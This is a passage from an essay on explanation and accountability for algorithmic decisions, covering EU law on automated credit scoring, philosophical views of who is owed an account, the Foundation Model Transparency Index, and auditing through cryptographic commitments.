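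Her argument applies only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, either because the institutions coerce them or because they distribute goods that people can hardly do without. It therefore does not cover everyone an organisation affects. It does extend beyond AI, since a bureaucracy without AI can be just as opaque. The argument is easier to defend than the all-affected principle because it rests on unavoidable power over something important, and many things affect people without involving such power.

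### What the applicant is owed

In practice, the view requires notice, reasons, a chance to contest the decision and a remedy. Notice would include telling the applicant that an outside firm's score contributed to the refusal. A remedy would have to correct the scoring firm's record as well as the bank's decision, or the next bank would repeat the mistake.

Each of these is worth little without the others. When Indiana tried automating decisions about who could receive welfare, people got denial notices citing a "failure to cooperate". Before, they could have called a caseworker to find out which document was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign, but now they had no one to ask. Vredenburgh, who recounts the case, points out that even people given a good explanation cannot get a decision overturned without an appeals process. That process is also no use to people who cannot tell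 whether they have grounds to appeal.

Sometimes people can contest a decision once they know the general rule, even if nobody explains their own case. The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, and the government sent them mistaken debt notices. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

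### The rights in EU law

EU law contains much of this view, spread over several articles. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) lists the main exceptions, including explicit consent, a contract and authorisation by a member state. A person whose consent or contract permits the decision can still ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the result. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski calls this "a version of algorithmic due process", in a passage quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

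Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a controller whether it makes such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars have long disagreed about whether this gives people a right to have an individual decision explained. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the GDPR mentions explanation explicitly only in recital 71, part of its preamble. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the controller owes some form of explanation.

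Both articles left a gap when a bank bought scores from another firm. The firm could say that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that it did not know how the firm had calculated the number. The Court of Justice addressed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused credit to a consumer on the basis of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer invoked Article 15 to ask how the scoring worked. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

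The Court held that the credit score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* highlights the Court's observation that too low a score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the applicant's legal protection. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The law firm A&O Shearman adds in *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. The Wiesbaden court still had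 to decide whether a German statute validly permitted the scoring.

The SCHUFA ruling helps with the problem of many hands, because the applicant can now bring a claim directly against the firm that scored her. But that claim depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score, which she cannot see from outside. If the bank's clerks regularly overrule the score, Article 22 may not apply to the firm.

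Article 86 of the AI Act, in the current text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets an affected person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. The right covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The table compares the three articles.

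| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | The person whose data the controller processes | The person subject to the decision, though the restriction applies without a request | The person subject to the decision |
| Whom does she ask? | The controller: the bank or, after SCHUFA, the scoring firm | The controller, as under Article 15 | The deployer: the bank |
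| What triggers the right? | Automated decision-making of the kind Article 22 covers | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, with such effects, that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What can she get? | Meaningful information about the logic | Human intervention and a chance to contest | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
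| Since when? | May 2018 | May 2018 | On paper, 2 August 2026; in effect, probably not before 2 December 2027 |

None of the three articles provides compensation, but a guide for businesses from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) says people often need an explanation before they can claim it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* finds similar rights in EU consumer credit law, so Article 86 may add less for borrowers than for people rejected by an employer or school.

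The date from which Article 86 applies is uncertain. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. It did not postpone Article 86. If the applicant asks for an explanation in December 2026, she can argue that the scoring model is already "listed in Annex III", the phrase Article 86 uses. The bank can reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

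The bank seems to have the better argument. An amended transitional provision, Article 111(2), exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. So a private bank might never owe an explanation under Article 86 for an old scoring model that nobody redesigns. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

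Article 86 also makes the bank explain a model it did not build. Article 13 is supposed to help by requiring the developer to inform deployers, but it is among the postponed rules. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes standard cards that would help deployers understand a system and could also help explain an individual result to the person affected.

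### A refusal in numbers

Suppose the scoring firm starts everyone at 530 points and adds 5 for each €1,000 of annual income. It subtracts 4 for each €1,000 of debt, 40 for each missed payment, and 30 for living in a district where many borrowers default. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600. The applicant earns €30,000, owes €12,000, has missed one payment and lives in one of those districts. Her score is 530 + 150 − 48 − 40 − 30 = 562, which is 38 points short.

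The bank could send her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, it could tell her that it would have approved her application if her income had been €37,600. She can use this without understanding the model, and the bank doesn't have to publish its formula. She can check whether the bank has her income right, and judge whether a better-paid job is realistic or whether she should stop applying for now. But other changes would also have raised her score.

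| Single change | New score | Loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €37,600 instead of €30,000 | 600 | Yes |
| Debt of €2,500 instead of €12,000 | 600 | Yes |
| No missed payment on the record | 602 | Yes |
| A district without the deduction | 592 | No |

If the missed payment is the old error that the data broker sold to the firm, she needs to know about it, because it gives her grounds to contest the refusal. Yet the bank could leave it out and tell her only that she needs a higher income, without saying anything false. It has an obvious reason to do so if it doesn't want to reopen the file.

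An explanation that changes one thing at a time would not mention the district, because changing the district alone does not turn the refusal into an approval. Yet someone across the boundary with the same debt and the same missed payment would need an income of only €31,600, so the applicant's address raises the income she needs by €6,000 a year. If the firm's deduction falls mostly on districts where an ethnic minority lives, she would surely want to know about it.

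A counterfactual also does not guarantee that her next application will succeed. If the bank raises its threshold to 610 before she applies again, an income of €37,600 will no longer be enough. And a counterfactual describes only how the model would respond to a change. A change that raises her score, such as moving a debt into her brother's name, may not make her any more likely to repay the loan.

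Vredenburgh therefore prefers explanations that combine the rules with general facts about what leads people to repay. She would add the main reasons for the rules when the explanation is meant for contesting a decision. The firm would then have to say why it deducts 30 points for an address, and the applicant could dispute the reason. This would serve the applicant better than the counterfactual, though the firm would have to reveal more about its model.

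### When a model touches nearly everyone

The view is most convincing when one organisation refuses one person something she needs. It is harder to apply to a developer whose language model has hundreds of millions of users. The model also affects the people its users write to, the translators whose work it replaces and the households that share a power grid with its data centres. If each of them could demand a personal explanation, the developer would have time for little else and nobody would get a substantial answer. The objection about petrol buyers and OPEC is even stronger here.

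Identifying the affected people is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the organisation decides. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants affected people to have a say in advance, since somebody has to identify those people before anyone knows what the effects will be. It matters less for accountability, which concerns past conduct, although people may still disagree about who caused what.

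Defenders can reply that the right covers only significant decisions about particular people, as it does in the GDPR and Article 86. Vredenburgh similarly thinks people have no right to an explanation when little is at stake. When a great deal is at stake and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with the rules. For benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations. Applicants also need less detail about any one score if banks use different scoring models, because a refusal from one bank then matters less.

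The limit makes the right workable but excludes some people. A translator whose fees fall because of a language model may lose more than the loan applicant does, but no one made a decision about her that she could contest. People exposed to a risk of catastrophe also have no such decision to contest, because the risk falls on everybody at once. Even for individual decisions, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* reports that many scholars doubt a right to explanation would be effective, partly because many automated decisions remain outside the GDPR's rules.

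### Patterns that one applicant cannot see

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups and approves 600 from one and 420 from the other. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, a ratio of 0.7. Kun describes the "four-fifths rule" in American hiring guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The rule does not govern European lending, but a gap this large would call for an explanation anywhere. None of the 580 people refused in the second group could discover the gap from their own letter, even if every letter were accurate.

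Vredenburgh proposes giving people free experts and advocates. If hundreds of applicants took their refusals to the same adviser, the adviser could compare them and notice patterns that no single applicant could see. Vredenburgh calls such a person a "collecting point", and cites welfare caseworkers and union representatives as people who already explain rules and argue on others' behalf.

The law also allows collective action. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf, and member states may let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation. A provision of the AI Act adds it to the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions. Going by the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, this provision has applied since 27 July 2026.

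Collective action can succeed but can be slow. In Houston, the school district used a proprietary algorithm to evaluate teachers and decide on dismissals and pay rises, although neither the teachers nor the district could find out how it reached its results. The teachers won in court, and the district stopped using the algorithm about a decade after introducing it. Kun contrasts this delay with how quickly companies can now develop and deploy AI.

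An adviser or a consumer body still needs the bank's own records. People who got their loans have no reason to visit an adviser, so she would see hundreds of refusals without knowing the approval rate for either group. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the national authority that supervises AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain systems. In those countries, an equality body may have no supervisor through which to request documentation.

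### Rights without money or expertise

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. He had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a hiring discrimination complaint with the federal agency responsible. Vredenburgh, who tells the story, thinks that in most cases like this one, if the applicant's father had not been a lawyer, nobody would have complained.

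She takes this to show that, besides evidence of wrongdoing, people need to know why the employer thinks a test result matters before they can see that the reason is bad. That seems right, but the story also suggests that an explanation would do little for someone with nobody to help her use it. Vredenburgh accepts this, which is another reason she wants people to have free expert help.

Advisers also reduce the cost of giving people useful explanations. A short, general explanation is cheap but may be too vague to act on, while a tailored one would require the bank to collect more data and spend more staff time on each applicant. Vredenburgh would have the organisation state its rules in general terms and let advisers apply them to individual cases, because an adviser who has learned how an institution works can use that knowledge for many clients. She cites existing duties, such as the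 American requirement that lenders give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, as evidence that organisations can bear the cost. She is vaguer about who should pay the advisers, saying only that states and companies may need to invest more.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT, the research group they are affiliated with, they object that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes serve important functions. The worry about targeting has some force in the loan case. If the missed payment is an error, the applicant mainly needs somebody to correct it, and she might prefer a quick check of her file to an account of how the model works. But she would not know to ask for that check unless somebody told her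 that the missed payment had counted against her.

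## The view that organisations must be open to the public at large

A social media company does little harm to one person by pushing her post down the feed, but it can change what a whole country argues about by doing the same to millions of posts. Rights to an explanation usually cover only significant decisions about particular people, and few of the people whose posts were pushed down would have a strong individual complaint. Some philosophers conclude that whoever runs such a system owes an account to the public as a whole.

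### Reasons that anyone could accept

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, starts with a bank whose automated system has refused a customer a loan. Like Bovens, he thinks the bank must justify its conduct to the customer, but the customer and the bank may disagree about what counts as an adequate justification. The bank might cite the past success of its machine-learning methods, the scientific rigour of a psychometric test or, more fancifully, divine providence, and the customer might be sceptical of all three. Giving an account becomes a formality if the bank's own standards settle the dispute, but if the customer's standards do, she can reject even the most accurate and responsible system because she holds unusual beliefs.

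Binns takes his answer from "public reason", an idea that the philosopher John Rawls did much to revive. On this view, citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality, so the rules they impose on each other should rest on principles that all reasonable people could accept. In an example Binns borrows from David Estlund, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, even if the Pope really were in direct contact with God. Binns would extend this test to anyone who uses algorithms to make decisions about people, though perhaps less strictly to companies than to governments.

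Some online lenders, for instance, check whether applicants use capital letters correctly on the form, because this correlates with creditworthiness. An applicant could accept the correlation and still reasonably deny that it is a fair ground for refusing her. Binns suggests that a widely accepted causal link would be easier to defend. She could object in the same way to the 30 points that the scoring firm deducts for living in a certain district. And if the bank can say only that a neural network produced the refusal, people may decide that the bank's justification fails by default.

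The test also limits what people can complain about. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a new scoring system removes the advantage. Those tenants will find it harder to get a home, but they cannot base their complaint on a principle that everyone else could accept.

Binns argues that testing each algorithm is not redundant, even though democratic legislatures are already supposed to make laws that citizens could accept. Lawmakers, he says, cannot foresee how every system will develop, and a company may not notice it is breaking a discrimination law until somebody makes it state its goals. This is plausible, but a bigger difficulty is that he leaves open which principles all reasonable people accept. Equality of opportunity would surely be among them, but the bank and the applicant could both appeal to it.

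For Binns, the public supplies the standard and the customer remains the forum.

### Why the public is owed an account

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, treats the public as the main forum. He argues that AI systems are increasingly used to govern people, meaning that those who run them settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. A company governs in this sense when it decides which posts to remove or which requests its chatbot will refuse. Lazar argues that such power must serve good ends, be exercised through proper procedures and be held by those with a right to it. He thinks only democratic authorisation can give them that right. His *Lecture I* (2024) traces the authority to govern to the community subject to the power.

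To show why authorisation has to be public, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to fine people for littering. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She can't prove that the town appointed her, so it is hard to see why you should obey her or why a passer-by should not interfere. The town failed to give her authority because it appointed her in secret.

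Lazar concludes that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those who govern her do so properly and have the right to govern. He calls this the publicity requirement. A company must be able to show, when asked, which rules its system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would flip the result, and which people made the choices behind it. It doesn't have to explain the mathematics of its model or write to everyone about every decision. It does need an audit trail that runs back to a public authorisation. Lazar thinks large platforms would fail this last test on copyright. Governments left enforcement to them, and to avoid liability they remove more than the law requires, so in effect they are rewriting copyright law without permission.

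He thinks Vredenburgh's right to explanation, which belongs to the individual, is compatible with his own view, but he doesn't think the individual can stand in for the public. The loan applicant may have no valid complaint about the refusal if she really was a bad risk, but her fellow citizens can still object if the firm had no right to set the rule. An individual also cannot see how concentrated the power has become. Courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret, to help decide whom to detain before trial. The chief executive of the company that makes it could change decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. No official could make that change without going through legislatures or courts.

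A regulator, however, may well see the whole pattern. Lazar objects to leaving everything to experts on the grounds that competence does not give anyone a right to rule, not even a wise and kindly dictator. But he allows representatives to receive an account on the public's behalf. An army should not publish how it uses AI against an enemy, but it should explain this in a secure setting to representatives whom citizens have entrusted with oversight. The same arrangement would work for a search engine that people could game if they knew its rules. The public need not read everything itself, provided it has authorised whoever does. This is a considerable concession, because a company could satisfy Lazar on its most sensitive systems while publishing very little.

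### Objections to the democratic argument

Lazar argues that medicine is unusual, so the fact that many people would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain doesn't show that accuracy matters more than openness in general. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, and patients have reason to trust doctors, whose interests are largely the same as theirs. Other fields often lack these conditions. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody will ever know what he would have done if released. Similarly, a bank that uses credit scores learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have done so.

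A company might also say that its users agreed to its terms. Lazar is sceptical, because most users, like the loan applicant, have no reasonable alternative, and because companies can use the data one person shares to draw conclusions about others who never agreed to anything.

It is harder to say which public he has in mind. A town, or a country with a parliament, can authorise someone to govern it, but the people subject to a leading language model live across most of the world and have no common procedure for authorising anyone. Publishing information to everybody partly avoids the problem, since a reader in Nairobi can open the same document as one in San Francisco. But she still has no representative who could receive the information the company keeps secret.

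### A hundred indicators

Lazar describes what information citizens need but gives no way to measure whether they get it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure this for AI companies. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, on which other products can be built. Researchers launched the index in October 2023 by assessing ten developers against 100 indicators (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). The latest edition came out in December 2025 and covers 13 developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

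Each indicator is a question on which a company scores either one point or zero. The questions start with what goes into building the model and end with how it is used. The last column shows the average number of points companies earned.

| Part of the index | Indicators | Example | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (data, labour, computing) | 34 | How does the developer pay the people who produce training data, and where do they live? | 9.2 |
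| Model | 30 | Did the developer evaluate risks before release and publish the results on release? | 13.8 |
| Downstream (use and effects) | 36 | What are the five largest government contracts for the model? | 17.8 |

The team asks each company to report on all 100 indicators for its flagship model. Seven companies did so in 2025. For the other six, which included Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled reports from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two team members then scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company saw its provisional score and could correct or add to its answers. These changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

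The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The range in 2025 was enormous.

| Company | Sells mainly to | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | 56 | 72 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Both | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | Consumers | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Both | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | Not scored | 14 |
| xAI | Both | Not scored | 14 |

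The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (the fourth is AI21 Labs, with 66) averaged 68. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged about 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers about 22. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks and therefore asks more questions. Four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored no better than several companies outside the group. But if the explanation is right, the public is getting information prepared for customers, and might get much less from a company whose customers don't ask.

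### Whether companies have become more secretive

Both the indicators and the companies changed between 2024 and 2025, so the drop of nearly a third in the average score does not show that companies disclosed that much less. Only nine of the 100 indicators are unchanged, while 55 are new and 36 are revised, split or merged versions of old ones. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that four companies appeared for the first time and that all of them came in the bottom half.

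The scores also depend on how the team gathered information. In 2023 it used only what companies had already published. In 2024 every scored company wrote its own report, and many included new information, which accounted for much of that year's rise in scores. In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest. This is probably partly because they were more willing to disclose information, but writing the report must also have raised their scores.

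Mistral's fall of 37 points reflects both a real change in policy and a change in how the team measured its transparency. Its flagship changed from a model that anyone could download to one that it kept closed, and it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's fall of 29 points is easier to interpret because Meta wrote its own report both times. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and it did not say which kinds of behaviour it had restricted, though it had done so for Llama 2.

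The best evidence of growing secrecy is that some companies have stopped disclosing information they used to share. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, stopped revealing how much data it had trained on. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report when asked also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Several leading developers have clearly become more secretive, but the index cannot show by how much.

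Wan and colleagues expected scores to improve in 2026, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the index's questions on data match the official template for that summary.

### Points for easy answers

Critics attacked the index as soon as it appeared. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index really measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. They also published the critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. Lambert defines transparency as "openness in good faith", and he thought the index had defined it to suit technology companies.

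The 2025 results give this complaint some support. All 13 companies earned points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes to the model, which any software firm would publish anyway. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, which also serve as advertising. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results on release. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model, so it is hard to know whether a good test result means anything. Yet each of these items is worth one point. The scorers check whether a company has answered the question, but the procedure Wan and colleagues describe includes no audit of whether the answer is true.

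Wan and colleagues concede part of the criticism, saying that earlier editions sometimes gave points for disclosures that were not useful, such as the statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". To earn the equivalent point now, a company must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have, and to get credit for a reproducible evaluation, it must release the code and prompts. Lambert was among the outsiders who reviewed the new indicators.

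They still reject the idea that transparency is the same as releasing a model for anyone to download. Companies that released their models scored higher on average, but Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all did so and finished in the bottom half, while Writer kept its model closed and came second. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports them. It found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

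Other changes made points easier to earn. After talking to companies, the team began asking only for the five largest sources of each kind of data. It also gives a point to a company that says it lacks a piece of information and names the supplier that has it, and generally does the same if a contract forbids disclosure. This is reasonable as a way to find out whom to ask next, which the problem of many hands makes difficult. But a company can earn the point for energy use this way without anyone outside learning how much energy it used.

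### Registers of government algorithms

Lazar's argument applies most directly to governments, because they govern in the ordinary sense. Some public bodies now list their algorithms in a register that anyone can read. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. In 2021 the United Kingdom introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common template for describing such tools, and in 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it.

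The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, as well as tools that deal with the public directly. Each record begins with a short description, for general readers, of what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. A more detailed part covers the data, the risks, the supplier and the role of human staff. This comes close to what Lazar asks for, because the record explains a whole system once instead of thousands of decisions separately, and it names the organisation that has to answer for the system.

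A register lists only the tools that organisations record in it. If a department has no record of a particular tool, a reader cannot tell whether the department doesn't have the tool or hasn't recorded it. The total number of records would not help her unless she also knew how many tools were in use. Registers of this kind also leave out private firms, so the applicant would find the welfare office's fraud detector there, if the office had recorded it, but not the score that led to her being refused the loan.

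### Who acts for the public?

The public can't summon or fine a company, so someone has to ask questions on the public's behalf. The index team questions companies, hears their replies and publishes a judgement, which is most of what Bovens requires of a forum. In 2024 companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. By 2025 some were also explaining why they withheld information. Google, for example, said that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models.

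But companies can ignore the team. It approached 23 developers in 2025, and ten of them, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, neither took part nor received a score. One said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. Among the companies the team scored, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one.

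Elected representatives are harder for companies to ignore than individual members of the public. Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers pressed Google about its public commitments when it was late publishing the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model. Voters can also elect legislators who make disclosure compulsory, as the EU and California have done for frontier developers' safety frameworks.

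Campaigners can use what companies and officials publish to check companies' conduct. In October 2026 the *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI's first year under its memorandum with California's attorney general. It found that the company had met the minimum requirements for control by its non-profit foundation "but not the intent", because nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The campaigners could check this because the memorandum is public, although only the attorney general can enforce it.

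None of these groups is the public, and only the lawmakers were elected. Wan and colleagues disclose their own connections. One of the index's leaders helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers, another co-founded an AI company, and a third took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. There is no sign that these connections affected the results. The choice of questions may matter more. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* justified the project by the needs of businesses, academics, policymakers and consumers. A translator whose fees have fallen because of a language model may not belong to any of these groups, and although one of the 100 indicators covers an assessment of the model's benefits, none specifically covers the work it replaces.

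## The view that organisations should answer to expert authorities and auditors

On this view, organisations should answer mainly to expert bodies, such as financial regulators, which act for people who could not get an answer themselves. A loan applicant cannot inspect a lender's scoring model, and the researchers who grade AI companies in public cannot fine those companies. A financial regulator employs people who understand credit models, can read the lender's files without publishing them, and can penalise the lender for what it finds.

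### Accountability through a surrogate

In *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls this surrogate accountability. She starts from the standard model, under which holding someone to account includes sanctioning them if they fail in their obligations without a justification or excuse. Weak people cannot do this to powerful ones, and inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, so she looks for a second-best arrangement that weak people could get. Rubenstein thinks surrogates can provide some of the benefits of ordinary accountability and have a few advantages over it. But she considers surrogate accountability usually inferior, and argues that it needs its own standards of evaluation.

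The loan case suggests why. The regulator can question the bank better than the applicant can, because it can compare thousands of refusals and doesn't need a loan from the bank. But the applicant did not hire the regulator and cannot dismiss it, and it may decide that cases like hers are not worth its time. She gives it no instructions, so she cannot judge it by whether it follows them, as she could with an ordinary agent. She has to judge it by whether it is competent and whether it pursues her interests or somebody else's.

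### Full disclosure, but only to overseers

De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, gives the most direct argument for showing experts what the public is not allowed to see. He concludes that only oversight bodies should see everything, including organisations' data and how they build and use their models, and that these bodies should call organisations to account "in our stead". He starts from the assumption that organisations should disclose all of this to everyone, and reaches his conclusion after examining four objections. Affected people would still get an explanation of the decisions made about them.

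De Laat does not object to all publicity. A website that ranks hotels by guests' reviews can safely publish its formula, because an owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms. Credit models are different because their variables only predict repayment, and people can sometimes change a predictor without changing what it predicts. Borrowers who learn that using credit cards counts against them can get rid of the cards and be no more likely to repay. Similarly, tax evaders who learn that large charitable donations attract inspectors can stop donating. De Laat thinks secrecy is the only reliable remedy for this "gaming" until modellers can build systems that withstand manipulation.

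The argument is sound but covers less than he suggests. The applicant would be gaming the system if she moved €9,500 of her debt into her brother's name to reach the bank's threshold, but not if she paid it off, because she would then really be better able to repay. The bank therefore has a reason to hide the variables that people can easily fake, but much less reason to hide the rest.

De Laat's other objections vary in strength. Publishing the training data would expose the borrowers in it, which seems a decisive reason not to give the data to everyone. Companies also say that competitors would copy their models. De Laat points out that open-source software firms survive without secrets, but he doubts that most companies will accept this, so confidential inspection is a political compromise. He would start with algorithms that serve public purposes and press private companies to follow.

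He also worries that revealing a model's use of race or religion could stigmatise people, and lists secrecy as one possible answer. This is his weakest argument, because people who share the trait may have the best grounds for complaint, and secrecy would hide those grounds from them.

The remaining objection is that nobody would understand the model anyway. One common technique trains several hundred decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their votes, so a refusal cannot be traced to any single tree. But this is a difficulty for the regulator as well as the public. De Laat accepts this and wants organisations to favour models people can interpret, even if those models are somewhat less accurate. He also regards the restriction to overseers as provisional, and would open models to the public if they became both intelligible and hard to game.

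### How to prove a procedure without publishing it

A regulator that reads a bank's formula today does not know whether the bank used the same formula for past decisions. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an organisation could prove to anyone that it did, while keeping the formula secret. The paper's goal is procedural regularity, which requires the organisation to fix its rule before it knows whose cases will come up, and then to apply the same rule to everybody.

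Their method relies on two tools from cryptography. The first, a commitment, works like a sealed envelope. A program turns a file into a short string of characters and an opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the string or later produce a different file that matches it. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information. For example, a trader could prove that she had paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices.

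Treating the bank and the scoring firm as one organisation is the simplest way to apply this to the refused loan. The organisation's rule is the points formula that gave the applicant 562 points when she needed 600.

1. In January, the bank makes a commitment to this rule. It publishes the resulting string, A, in a newspaper, and keeps the rule and the opening key.
2. In May, the applicant applies. The bank makes a second commitment, B, to the data about her.
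3. Her score is too low, so the bank refuses her and makes a third commitment, C, to the refusal.
4. The bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, produces the decision in C. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody learns the formula or her income from it.
5. If she goes to court, the judge can order the bank to hand over the rule and the opening key, and can check that they match the string from January.

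Suppose a clerk refused a man with 605 points because the clerk disliked him. Under the rule in A, 605 points are enough, so the bank could not produce a valid proof of that refusal. It also could not substitute a more defensible rule after he complained, because the new rule would not match the string in the newspaper. If the bank withheld the opening key, a court could infer that the key would have hurt the bank's case, as courts sometimes do when a litigant destroys evidence.

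Procedures that involve chance need an extra precaution. The United States allocates some visas by lottery, and a dishonest operator could rerun the draw until the applicants they favoured won. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software derive all its random choices from one starting number. The operator would commit to part of that number in advance and the applicant would supply another part, so that neither could control the draw.

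None of this shows that the rule is fair. A bank that deducts 30 points from everyone in a minority district could prove that it did so consistently. Nor does the proof show that the data were true. If the applicant's missed payment is an old error, the bank has committed to false data, though she could discover this if the bank gave her the opening key to her own data.

An overseer can also ask for proof of other properties, such as that a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The choice of property matters a great deal, and cryptography cannot settle it. The bank can prove that it would have refused this applicant wherever she lived, because she would have had only 592 points even without the deduction for her district. But if the regulator asks for proof that her score did not depend on her district, the bank cannot supply it.

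*Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a short summary of work by Kroll and colleagues, presents procedural regularity as the basis for investigating whether a system discriminates or breaks the law. It does not claim that procedural regularity can show that a system is fair. That position is reasonable, since there is little point in debating the fairness of a rule that an organisation may not have used.

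The computation such proofs require is a further obstacle. Researchers who described one system on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website called it a first step, and it handled only logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. That might be enough for many credit scores, but large language models are vastly bigger.

### Testers, auditors and confidential filings

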